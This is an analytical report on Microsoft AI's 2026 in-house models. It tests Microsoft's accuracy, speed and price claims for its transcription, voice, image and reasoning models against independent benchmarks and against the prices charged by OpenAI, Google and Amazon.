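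According to Microsoft (2026), independent raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. It also matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can make working changes to real software projects. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on that test and 97.0% on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students.

These were good results for a mid-sized first attempt, but they did not put Microsoft at the frontier. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) noted that Opus 4.6 had come out in February. Microsoft had therefore matched a four-month-old competitor on one kind of work. Suleyman placed the model among the strongest "in its weight class". It was in private preview, so only customers Microsoft selected could use it.

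Microsoft published much clearer training rules for MAI-Thinking-1 than for MAI-Transcribe-1. In the model's technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) wrote that it used no text generated by language models in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also tried to remove AI-generated material from its collected data, and it used no open-source training datasets. In later stages, however, Microsoft did train the model on outputs from its own earlier versions. This is also distillation, but from models that Microsoft owned.

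The other June models extended what the April ones could do:

- MAI-Image-2.5 could edit pictures as well as create them.
- MAI-Transcribe-1.5 covered 43 languages instead of 25 and could be steered toward specialised vocabulary.
- MAI-Voice-2 spoke 15 languages, while MAI-Voice-1 had launched with only English.
- MAI-Code-1-Flash, with 5 billion active parameters, wrote code in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. Suleyman compared it to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest kind of model.

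Live transcription was still missing. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* lists real-time streaming and speaker labelling under "What's next", two months after Microsoft had promised them for MAI-Transcribe-1.

### From July to the Ignite conference

In July Microsoft released the delayed MAI Voice 2 Flash and added MAI Image 2.5 Pro, its highest-quality image model at the time. Microsoft AI announced that Bing Image Creator now used only in-house models by default. Image generation is therefore the clearest case of Microsoft switching from OpenAI's models to its own, rather than just having an alternative.

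Office work was a more limited example. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes how the company trained MAI-Code-1-Flash further on spreadsheet tasks. It reports that the resulting model performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks and cost less to run. This suggests that a small model can replace a much larger one when the work is narrow and repetitive. It is little evidence about unusual tasks, where the larger model's broader abilities are more useful.

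By mid-October Microsoft AI listed new versions of its coding, speech, transcription and image models. The new transcription model fixed the shortcomings that had made MAI-Transcribe-1 awkward for meetings. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2*, it covered 60 languages, identified speakers, timestamped every word and had a streaming version for live use. Microsoft had also started a line of security models, MAI Cyber. Microsoft AI's *Bringing Ode Poetry to life with MAI’s audio models* lists the line's first update among its related stories.

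At the Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft announced seven more models. They included two for coding, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, as well as MAI Cyber 2 Flash and MAI Image 2.7. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) also listed MAI Realtime 1 and MAI Decision 1.1. MAI Realtime 1 takes in speech and answers aloud, so a developer could use it for conversations without connecting separate models for listening and talking.

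Microsoft advertised most of these models as good value. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for much less money. It also reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E security benchmark.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes the coding models as built for "everyday enterprise coding tasks". Smith (2026) used a blunter but consistent headline, *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*. A model that averages 98% of a frontier model's score may still do much worse on the hardest few tasks, for which customers are most likely to pay for a frontier model.

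### How far Microsoft was from the frontier in December 2026

By November Microsoft could have handled the whole book-club request with its own models, from live transcription to the spoken reply. But it still had no video model, and its catalogue on 17 November still listed MAI-Thinking-1, the mid-sized model from June, as its reasoning model. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer generations since June, as Microsoft's own comparisons for MAI Code 2 showed.

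Microsoft was preparing a much stronger general model. On 15 October it announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion at a time. The training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or about 14.6 million chip-hours, which shows how much the shortage of computing power had eased for Suleyman's team since April. But MAI-Base-2 is a base model, trained to predict text, and needs further training before it can work as an assistant.

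Business Insider reported that Suleyman told employees MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, with only a quarter of the computing power used in training. A Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), adds that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. The partnership thus helped Microsoft measure its progress toward independence from OpenAI. The summary also notes that Copilot and other Microsoft products were still using OpenAI's models.

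A public comparison followed on 22 November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies report how well their models predict text, and Suleyman responded the same day. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reported the results as log-perplexity. To calculate this, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

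log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

A lower number means better prediction.

| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| MAI-1 Base | 0.878 |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 |
| An OpenAI model that produced mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 |

If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.819 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 44%, compared with 47% for a score of 0.76. This small difference adds up over a long text, and further improvements usually take much more computing power. The gap between MAI-2 Base and OpenAI's best listed model is about 0.06, roughly the improvement from MAI-1 Base to MAI-2 Base, so by this measure Microsoft was about one generation behind.

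In public, Suleyman said MAI-2 Base was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not repeat his claim to employees that it was better. He acknowledged that the comparison was a single measure of pre-training on OpenAI's own data. It does not show how well a finished model would reason, write code or follow instructions.

MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, so the two companies' scores are comparable. The tokenizer is a small exception to Suleyman's statement in June that Microsoft had built "every component of the system" itself. A tokenizer only divides text into tokens, so sharing one does not make one model a copy of another.

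In early December, Microsoft was close to the frontier in several specialised areas, about a generation behind in pre-training, and further behind in the general reasoning models that customers could use. MAI-2 Base had roughly matched GPT-5.6 at the pre-training stage, but Microsoft was already comparing itself with GPT-5.6 in Excel in July. To meet Suleyman's 2027 target, Microsoft still had to turn MAI-2 Base into a finished product and catch up with the progress OpenAI had made in the meantime.

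## The accuracy and speed claims behind the prices

Suleyman's launch post promised models that were "Better, faster, and cheaper than our competitors". The claims about quality matter as much as the prices, because a customer who has to pay someone to correct the transcripts may not save money. Microsoft published the most evidence for the accuracy of MAI-Transcribe-1. It gave one ranking and one speed comparison for MAI-Image-2, and only a speed figure for MAI-Voice-1.

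### Counting the errors in a transcript

Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure of a transcription model's accuracy. A tester compares the model's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the model replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). The tester then divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If someone says "find me a free hour on Thursday" and the software writes "find me free hour on Tuesday please", it has left out "a", replaced "Thursday" and added "please". Three errors in seven spoken words give a WER of 43%. A lower WER is better, and a model that adds many words can score above 100%.

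WER counts every error equally, although a wrong day matters far more than a missing "a". Names cause many of the serious errors. In a demonstration of the later MAI-Transcribe-1.5, Microsoft AI showed the model writing "Oif" for Aoife and "Societal" for Xochitl until the user supplied a list of names. *mu-bench* (2026), a test based on phone calls to an AI banking agent in five languages, instead scores each utterance with a language model calibrated against human judgement.

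The result also depends on what the tester counts as an error. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, first converts both transcripts to a common form. Under its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, "twenty five" then matches "25", and fillers such as "um" are removed. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words, so the tester also has to decide how to divide the text. Two WER figures are therefore comparable only if the same tester produced them under the same rules.

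### Read sentences and real conversations

Microsoft based its accuracy claim on FLEURS, a public speech test set introduced by Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022). It covers 102 languages, with about 12 hours of speech in each. Speakers read aloud sentences from FLoRes-101, a collection for testing machine translation. Every language has the same sentences in translation, so a model cannot do better in one language simply because the speakers discussed easier subjects.

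People in meetings and on phone calls break off, correct themselves and talk over each other, which people reading aloud rarely do. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) lists accents, strong emotion, background noise and natural conversation as conditions that make transcription harder and existing tests rarely cover.

Error rates can vary widely with the type of recording, even within one language. In English tests of MAI-Transcribe-1.5, Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) reported a WER of 1.6% on European Parliament speeches and 4.0% on company earnings calls, which have technical language and overlapping speakers.

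Microsoft AI claimed that MAI-Transcribe-1 reliably handled background noise, poor recordings and overlapping speech. Its launch post supported this with three short demonstrations, set in a café, an office and a concert, but gave no error rates for noisy audio. The office example is impressive because the speakers switch between Spanish and English mid-sentence, but a company can choose which demonstrations to publish.

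### First on average, first in 11 languages

VentureBeat reported that MAI-Transcribe-1 had an average word error rate of 3.8% across its 25 languages, a figure The AI Economy attributed to Microsoft. That is about one error in every 26 words, and the lowest average of the five models Microsoft compared. The 25 languages are about a quarter of those in the FLEURS benchmark.

The results for individual languages were more mixed. The model ranked first in 11 of the 25 languages. In the other 14, it beat Whisper-large-v3 in all of them and Google's model in 11, according to the footnote in Suleyman's post. VentureBeat gives the totals for the two closest competitors, OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and Scribe v2 from the speech company ElevenLabs, which the footnote leaves out.

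| Competitor | Languages in which MAI-Transcribe-1 was ahead | Languages in which it was not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 | 25 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 3 |
| ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 | 15 | 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe | 15 | 10 |

Leaving ties aside, both Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe were more accurate than MAI-Transcribe-1 in at least six languages, which put Microsoft's model third or lower in those languages. Each competitor matched or beat it in ten languages, all of which must be among the 14 in which it did not come first, so the two groups of ten overlap in at least six.

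A model can lose in 14 languages and still have the best average if its losses are narrow and its wins are larger. The average is the right measure for a company that wants one model for all 25 languages, but a company that transcribes only Spanish calls needs the Spanish result and may be better off with a competitor.

Nadella's claim on X is therefore defensible only as a statement about the average, and only among the models that Microsoft tested. The model led in 11 of the 25 languages, so a caption in The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor* overstated the result by saying it led in "most" of them.

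### Which OpenAI model and which Google model

Whether Microsoft had beaten OpenAI depends on which OpenAI model is used for comparison. Whisper-large-v3 dates from 2023, and anyone can download it and run it without paying OpenAI. By 2026 it was fairly easy to beat. Shortly before the launch, The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported that it had a word error rate of 4.2% in English, in the middle of the ranking, while Scribe v2 led with 2.3%.

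GPT-Transcribe is OpenAI's newer, paid alternative to Whisper, and is probably the product that Microsoft AI called GPT-4o-Transcribe in June. By Microsoft's own figures, MAI-Transcribe-1 makes fewer errors than Whisper in every supported language, but fewer than GPT-Transcribe in only three out of five.

The Google model is harder to identify because Microsoft's documents use different names for it. The footnote to Suleyman's post, Moneypenny's post and the Microsoft AI model card name "Gemini 3.1 Flash". The Microsoft AI post about the model names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper version. VentureBeat used both names for what was evidently one result, since it gave 22 wins out of 25 each time.

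The Gemini model in Microsoft's comparison was almost certainly Flash-Lite. The Decoder used that name in its caption to Microsoft's chart of the results by language. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026), which repeats the comparison two months later, also lists "Gemini-flash-lite". Someone is more likely to have left out "Lite" by mistake than to have added it. MAI-Transcribe-1 therefore beat one of Google's cheapest models, which is little evidence of how it compared with Google's best.

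### Fourth place in an independent test

Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) provided an outside check on launch day. Artificial Analysis tests models on about eight hours of English audio. Half of the score comes from the kind of speech that voice assistants handle, a quarter from the European Parliament and a quarter from earnings calls. The assistant recordings are private, so developers cannot train models on them. FLEURS is public, which makes it easier to tune a model to the test, although there is no sign that Microsoft did this.

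MAI-Transcribe-1 came fourth with a WER of 3.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro High and Mistral's Voxtral Small both scored 2.9%, and Scribe v2 scored 2.3%. Few customers would notice the difference between 3.0% and 2.9%, which is one error per thousand words. Scribe v2 has a larger lead, with about 23 errors per thousand words compared with MAI-Transcribe-1's 30.

This result contradicts, at least for English, Suleyman's broad statement to VentureBeat that Microsoft now had "the very best in the world for transcription". It does not refute Microsoft's claim about FLEURS, which covers other languages and a different set of competitors. Two of the three models that finished ahead were missing from Microsoft's comparison, which shows how much the choice of competitors mattered.

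### Third family, fifth model

For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft relied on Arena, a website where people compare AI models. A user enters a description, sees pictures from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one used for chess players. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the expected chance that voters prefer the first is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

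Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 100-point lead raises the stronger model's chance to about 64%. The ranking measures which pictures people like, but does not directly measure whether a diagram is correct or a company could use the picture in an advertisement.

Microsoft AI announced in March that MAI-Image-2 was "the #3 model family" on Arena. Arena's *March 2026* (2026), the site's monthly summary, records that MAI-Image-2 entered the model ranking in fifth place. Both are correct because a family includes all of a company's versions of a model, so a company with three models in the top four takes three places in the model ranking but only one in the family ranking.

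One of Arena's category rankings shows how this works. On 9 April Arena (2026) listed these top five for photorealistic and cinematic pictures:

| Place among models | Company | Score | Place among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1266 | 1 |
| 2 | Google | 1248 | |
| 3 | OpenAI | 1245 | 2 |
| 4 | Google | 1243 | |
| 5 | Microsoft AI | 1211 | 3 |

At these scores, voters would be expected to choose Microsoft's picture over the leading Google model's about 42% of the time. That is a strong result for a team of fewer than ten people, but customers had four higher-rated models to choose from.

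Suleyman correctly wrote "#3 family" on X. Neowin's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 cracks the top 3, challenging Google and OpenAI* (2026) quoted the post but stated that the model itself ranked third. The Next Web also reported that the model had "debuted at number three". Both named one Google model and one OpenAI model as the only ones ahead of it, which suggests they counted only the best model from each company.

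The ranking is also the most likely basis for Suleyman's "top three lab" remark to VentureBeat. In March, Microsoft AI had described itself more precisely as one of the top three "text-to-image labs". The broader claim does not hold even for transcription, since ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral all finished ahead of Microsoft in the Artificial Analysis test.

### The speed claims

Microsoft's best-known speed claim was that MAI-Transcribe-1 processed recordings 2.5 times as fast as Azure Fast, Microsoft's existing transcription service. The comparison was useful to customers who already paid for Azure Fast, but it did not show how the new model compared with Google's or OpenAI's. Microsoft made the measurement itself, and its launch posts did not give the length of the recordings or the time either service took.

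In its independent test, Artificial Analysis found that MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribed about 69 seconds of audio per second, or an hour in about 52 seconds, including the delay from sending the file over the internet. It was the fastest of the five most accurate models in the ranking. If Microsoft's ratio also held under these conditions, Azure Fast would have needed a little over two minutes for the same hour of audio.

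Microsoft also measured MAI-Voice-1's speed itself, reporting a minute of speech generated in one second, and gave no comparison with other speech models. Moneypenny added that this took a single GPU but did not say which kind, and GPUs differ greatly in speed.

The figure is also more relevant to producing an audiobook, where ten hours of speech would take ten minutes at this rate, than to talking with an assistant, where users care about how soon the reply starts. That delay also depends on the network and on the language model that writes the words, and Microsoft did not publish it in its launch posts. Nor did it publish a score for how natural the voice sounded, describing the model only as "top-tier".

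Suleyman's post also said that MAI-Image-2 was at least twice as fast on Foundry and Copilot "with similar quality". VentureBeat took this to mean twice as fast as its predecessor. Microsoft based the figure on real use of its services, which is better evidence than a laboratory test on a few chosen prompts. But it did not say how many seconds an image took, so the figure does not show whether MAI-Image-2 is faster than competing models.

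### Half of whose GPUs?

The claim that MAI-Transcribe-1 needed half the GPUs of its competitors had the least support. Moneypenny put it at "approximately 50% lower GPU cost than leading alternatives" in one place and "nearly half the GPU cost" in another. The second version has a footnote, but it contains only the FLEURS rankings, which support the accuracy claim in the same sentence.

It is unclear how Microsoft could have made the comparison for every competitor. Microsoft could run Whisper on its own chips, and it hosts OpenAI's paid models on Azure. But ElevenLabs does not publish how many GPUs Scribe v2 uses, and Google runs Gemini largely on chips it designs itself, called TPUs. The claim is therefore probably based on a comparison with OpenAI's models, or partly on estimates.

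The speed measured by Artificial Analysis does not confirm Microsoft's claim of half the GPU cost either. A service can be fast because its model is efficient or because its owner assigns more chips to each request, and an outside tester can measure only the time. The model card gives no GPU figure. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1* page in the Foundry catalogue had no figures for accuracy, speed or GPU use in late November, when the model was still in preview. Half the GPU cost is plausible for a small, specialised model and would help explain the low price, but customers could not verify it.

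### How the later transcription models ranked

Microsoft's position in transcription improved with each new model in 2026.

| Model | Average WER on FLEURS | English WER and rank at Artificial Analysis | Time to transcribe one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 (April) | 3.8% in 25 languages | 3.0%, fourth | About 52 seconds |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | 4.86% in 43 languages | 2.4%, third | About 13 seconds |
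| MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | 5.2% in 60 languages, 3.4% in the top 25 | 2%, second | About 10 seconds, according to Microsoft |

Each new FLEURS average includes more languages, and many of the added ones have less recorded speech to learn from, so the rising averages do not mean that the models became worse. The fairest comparison is for the top 25 languages, where the average fell from 3.8% to 3.4%, the figure Microsoft AI lists for MAI-Transcribe-2.

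The English scores are not strictly comparable over time, because Artificial Analysis changed its rules in April and again in May to stop counting some harmless formatting differences as errors. But Scribe v2's score fell only from 2.3% to 2.2% between April and June, so most of Microsoft's improvement in those months was probably real.

In June Microsoft had a modest lead on FLEURS. Its model card for MAI-Transcribe-1.5 lists an average word error rate of 4.86%, compared with 5.53% for Scribe v2, 5.63% for Google's model and 5.73% for OpenAI's. The difference from Scribe v2 is about one word in 150. In English, Artificial Analysis still ranked Scribe v2 ahead of Microsoft's model, and both trailed a new Alibaba model that scored 1.7%.

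By September Microsoft was also documenting its claims better. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) specifies that the FLEURS results come from the test set and that the model had to identify the language itself. The speed comparison now named competitors and came from an outside tester. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured the model at ten times the speed of GPT-Transcribe, seven times that of Scribe v2 and five times that of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe.

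The title of that announcement still claimed more than its contents supported. "Most accurate" was true of the FLEURS average, but Microsoft acknowledged second place at Artificial Analysis in the same text. By late November Microsoft held first place in Artificial Analysis's separate ranking for live transcription, where Microsoft AI reported a WER of 2.5% for the streaming version.

### How the later image models ranked

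OpenAI's new GPT Image 2 soon overtook MAI-Image-2. In late April, Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026) reported that GPT Image 2 led the Arena ranking by more than 240 points, the largest gap the site had recorded. A lead of that size implies that voters would prefer its picture to the runner-up's about 80% of the time.

Microsoft responded on 26 May with a preview of MAI-Image-2.5. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) again advertised third place, this time among individual models. Arena's announcement, which the website traeai reposted, listed the model at 1,254 points, 72 more than MAI-Image-2. Arena also said that only Google DeepMind and OpenAI had previously occupied the top five, so MAI-Image-2 had evidently lost its fifth place in little more than two months.

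In August Microsoft moved up to second on Arena with MAI-Image-2.6. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) put the model 79 points above version 2.5. A few weeks later, Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* reported that it ranked second on Arena for both creating and editing images, and first for editing in Artificial Analysis's own image rankings.

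OpenAI's next models reached Arena on 8 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). By late October Microsoft was second for image editing at Artificial Analysis too. 凤凰网's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026) reported a score of 1,193 for a preview of MAI-Image-2.7, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst but ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. The preview could edit pictures but not yet create them.

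## The prices compared with those of Google, OpenAI and Amazon

Microsoft's prices started at $0.36 per hour of audio for MAI-Transcribe-1 and $22 per million characters of text for MAI-Voice-1. MAI-Image-2 started at $5 per million prompt tokens plus $33 per million tokens of generated image. Suleyman and Moneypenny both used the words "starts at", but neither described a more expensive option or a discount for large customers.

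Competitors often bill in other units, such as minutes, audio tokens or whole pictures, so a buyer has to convert the prices before comparing them.

### What Microsoft claimed about its prices

Taken literally, the launch post's phrase "cheaper than our competitors" covers all three models and every competitor, including OpenAI and small companies that sell only speech models.

The same post made a narrower claim for MAI-Transcribe-1, that it had "the best price-performance of any large cloud provider". Price-performance is the quality or speed a customer gets for each dollar, so a product can lead on it without having the lowest price. The post called MAI-Image-2's price-to-performance "competitive" and said that efficient use of GPUs made MAI-Voice-1 affordable, but it did not claim the best price-performance for either model.

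Suleyman told VentureBeat that the models would be "the cheapest of any of the hyperscalers", naming Amazon and Google. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI is not one, so his claim does not cover it, but TechCrunch reported that the models were cheaper than OpenAI's.

### Transcription at the same price as OpenAI's

OpenAI charged about $0.006 per minute for GPT-4o-Transcribe, its main paid transcription model, or $0.36 per hour, the same as Microsoft's price. *Öffentliche LLM-API-Preise*, a website that tracks AI prices, recorded the figure on OpenAI's site on 30 March 2026, three days before Microsoft's launch. The figure is an estimate because OpenAI bills this model by the token, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An hour of fast talking therefore costs slightly more than an hour with long pauses.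 OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper also cost $0.006 per minute, according to Metronome, a billing software company.

OpenAI also had a cheaper option, GPT-4o-mini-Transcribe, which it released in March 2025 at roughly half the price of the full model, according to LLM Reference. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list as of autumn 2026, gives the mini model's price as $0.003 per minute, or $0.18 per hour.

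Azure's fast transcription, the older Microsoft service used as the baseline for the new model's speed claim, cost the same as the new model. Replying to a customer's question from November 2025, Jha (2025), in *How much is the pricing of using the diarization add on feature*, said that it cost $0.36 per hour and that labelling the speakers was free. Azure's standard speech recognition cost $1 per hour, according to SriLakshmi C (2025), in *speech to text costing 1 hr is crazy no bulk avail*.

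The table shows what a call centre would pay to transcribe 1,000 hours of recorded calls, which is 60,000 minutes.

| Service | Listed price | Price per hour | 1,000 hours of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | $0.36 per hour | $0.36 | $360 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-Transcribe | about $0.006 per minute | $0.36 | $360 |
| OpenAI Whisper, hosted | $0.006 per minute | $0.36 | $360 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini-Transcribe | about $0.003 per minute | $0.18 | $180 |
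| Azure fast transcription (November 2025) | $0.36 per hour | $0.36 | $360 |
| Azure standard speech recognition (February 2025) | $1 per hour | $1.00 | $1,000 |

So MAI-Transcribe-1 was no cheaper than OpenAI's comparable model or the Azure service it improved on, and it cost twice as much as OpenAI's smaller model. For phone calls, Azure's older service had the advantage of showing who was speaking, which MAI-Transcribe-1 could not yet do. A call centre that switched would have received faster transcripts for the same $360, but would have needed another way to separate the speakers.

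The price difference is small compared with the cost of fixing mistakes. Suppose the call centre pays someone $20 an hour to correct transcripts. The 18 cents it saves on each hour of audio by choosing OpenAI's mini model would pay for about 32 seconds of that person's time. If MAI-Transcribe-1 saved more correction time than that, it would be cheaper overall. Microsoft's published accuracy comparison did not include the mini model, so a buyer would have had to test both.

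This also makes the claim about price-performance easier to defend than the claim about being cheaper. Microsoft AI wrote that it was "passing efficiency gains directly to customers", but the price was the same as for Azure's fast transcription, so customers got the gains as a better product rather than a lower price. Microsoft said the model needed about half the GPU cost of leading alternatives, but it did not charge half their price.

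Microsoft may have chosen $0.36 because it offered the new model through an existing product and kept that product's price. OpenRouter's *MAI-Transcribe 1.5*, a reseller's page about the June successor, also lists $0.36 and notes that the model runs through Azure's existing fast transcription interface.

Large customers had few ways to lower the bill. SriLakshmi C, answering for Microsoft in February 2025, told a customer that Azure's $1 service had no bulk discounts or subscriptions. Microsoft's *Purchase commitment tier pricing*, written for the Chinese edition of Azure, does describe lower rates for customers who commit to a fixed fee. It lists those rates for standard speech recognition and Azure's older neural voices but does not mention the MAI models. OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait, but it lists only one price for each transcription model, so the discount may not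 apply to them.

### Speech that cost more than Azure's older voices

MAI-Voice-1 cost 47% more than the text-to-speech service Microsoft already sold. *How to pricing the Azure Speech to Speech service* (stonefishy, 2025) listed Azure's neural voices at $15 per million characters in August 2025, and CostBench's *Microsoft Speech Services Pricing 2026* listed the same price the following year.

A typical novel has about 500,000 characters, counting spaces. Turning it into an audiobook would have cost:

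| Service | Listed price | 500,000-character book |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-1 | $22 per million characters | $11.00 |
| Azure neural voices | $15 per million characters | $7.50 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini TTS | $12 per million audio tokens | Depends on the length of the recording |

A small publisher might have paid nothing to use Azure's older voices, because stonefishy also listed a free allowance of 500,000 characters per month, the length of one such book.

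OpenAI's price is harder to compare. According to the unofficial *2025/2026 Complete OpenAI Model Cost Calculator*, OpenAI charges for the sound its speech model produces, at $12 per million audio tokens, as well as for the text it reads. The same book therefore costs more if the voice reads slowly. At an ordinary pace of about 15 characters per second, it would last a little over nine hours, or roughly 33,000 seconds. The $11 Microsoft charged would buy about 917,000 of OpenAI's audio tokens. Ignoring the small charge for text, OpenAI would be cheaper if its model used fewer than about 27 tokens per second of speech.

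A saving of $3.50 is too small to affect the choice of a narrator, so the price difference matters mainly to companies that generate speech continuously, such as those with automated phone lines. At a billion characters a month, MAI-Voice-1 would cost $22,000 and Azure's older voices $15,000. A customer might reasonably pay the extra $7,000 for a more expressive voice, but would have had to listen to both to judge the difference.

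### From token prices to picture prices

Microsoft and OpenAI both bill finished pictures in tokens. To find what one picture costs, a customer needs to know how many tokens it uses as well as the price of a token:

cost = (prompt tokens × prompt price + picture tokens × picture price) / 1,000,000

The text prompt adds little to the price of an image. Microsoft's *Generate Images with MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2e*, a guide for developers, assumes 75 tokens for an average prompt. At $5 per million tokens, 1,000 such prompts cost less than 38 cents. OpenAI charged the same $5 for text, so the comparison depends almost entirely on what each company charges for the generated image.

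The guide estimates that a square MAI-Image-2 picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels uses about 1,056 tokens. At $33 per million tokens, 1,000 pictures would cost $34.85. Resellers' prices for related models suggest 1,024 tokens instead. fal's *microsoft/mai-image-2.5* bills each picture from the later MAI-Image-2.5 as 1,024 tokens. At that count, 1,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2 would cost $33.79.

OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5*, the product page for the company's newest image model at the time of the launch, lists a price of $32 per million picture tokens, slightly less than Microsoft's $33. It also lists prices of $0.009, $0.034 and $0.133 for a square picture at low, medium and high quality. According to *GPT-Image-1.5 rolling out in the API and ChatGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a low-quality picture uses 272 tokens and a medium-quality one uses 1,056. The price of a high-quality picture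 implies that it uses about 4,160 tokens.

Google charged per image for its Imagen 4 models. In August, invideo's *AI Image Model Pricing* (2026) listed the Fast version at $0.02, the standard version at $0.04 and Ultra at $0.06. It listed Alibaba's Qwen 2.0 at $0.035. The table uses these prices and leaves out the cost of the prompts.

| Model | Price per million picture tokens | Tokens per square picture | 1,000 pictures |
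|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2 | $33 | 1,024 to 1,056 | $34 to $35 |
| GPT Image 1.5, low | $32 | 272 | $9 |
| GPT Image 1.5, medium | $32 | 1,056 | $34 |
| GPT Image 1.5, high | $32 | about 4,160 | $133 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | Billed per picture | | $20 |
| Imagen 4 | Billed per picture | | $40 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | Billed per picture | | $60 |
| Qwen 2.0 | Billed per picture | | $35 |

Microsoft's image price was almost identical to OpenAI's for medium quality. If MAI-Image-2 used 1,024 tokens per picture, the two prices were exactly the same, because 1,024 times 33 and 1,056 times 32 both equal 33,792. Microsoft's transcription price also matched OpenAI's to the cent, so Microsoft seems more likely to have set out to match OpenAI than to undercut it, though the similarity in image prices could be a coincidence.

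Whether Microsoft offered the better deal depends on which quality setting of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produces pictures comparable to those of MAI-Image-2, which had no quality setting and let developers choose only the prompt and dimensions. When Microsoft tested speed two weeks later, it compared its models with GPT Image 1.5 at the high setting. MAI-Image-2 cost about a quarter as much as that setting. Customers satisfied with medium quality saved nothing by choosing Microsoft, and those who needed only rough drafts could pay OpenAI about a quarter of Microsoft's price.

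OpenAI also sold an older, smaller model, GPT Image 1 Mini, for $8 per million image tokens. At 1,056 tokens per image, 1,000 medium-quality images would cost about $8.45. The actual cost may have been somewhat higher, since a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the model's price per image did not match its price per token.

OpenAI took 50% off for customers who could wait and submit their work as a batch, Metronome reported, and the price tracker CloudPrice lists batch prices for GPT Image 1.5. The discount would cut the price of 1,000 medium-quality pictures to about $17, roughly half of what MAI-Image-2 cost. Microsoft offered no batch discount in its launch posts. An advertising agency that needed 1,000 variations by the next morning would therefore probably have paid less at OpenAI, but about the same at either company if its designers had to wait for each picture.

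OpenAI charged more for larger pictures, but about the same per pixel. A medium-quality picture of 1536 by 1024 pixels cost $0.05, about one and a half times the price of a square one, and had one and a half times as many pixels. MAI-Image-2 could not make pictures of that size.

### Which of the April claims held

| Claim | Transcription | Speech | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheaper than our competitors" | False: OpenAI charged the same or half | No evidence | False as a general claim: cheaper than OpenAI only at high quality |
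| Best price-performance of any large cloud provider | Plausible but unproven | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Cheapest of any hyperscaler | Unproven | False if Azure's older voices count | Probably false: Imagen 4 Fast cost less |

The launch post's broad claim was wrong mainly because of OpenAI's prices. TechCrunch's version of the claim was wrong for transcription, and right for images only if the customer would otherwise have used OpenAI's high setting. Suleyman's statement to VentureBeat was more careful because it left out OpenAI, whose prices Microsoft had matched.

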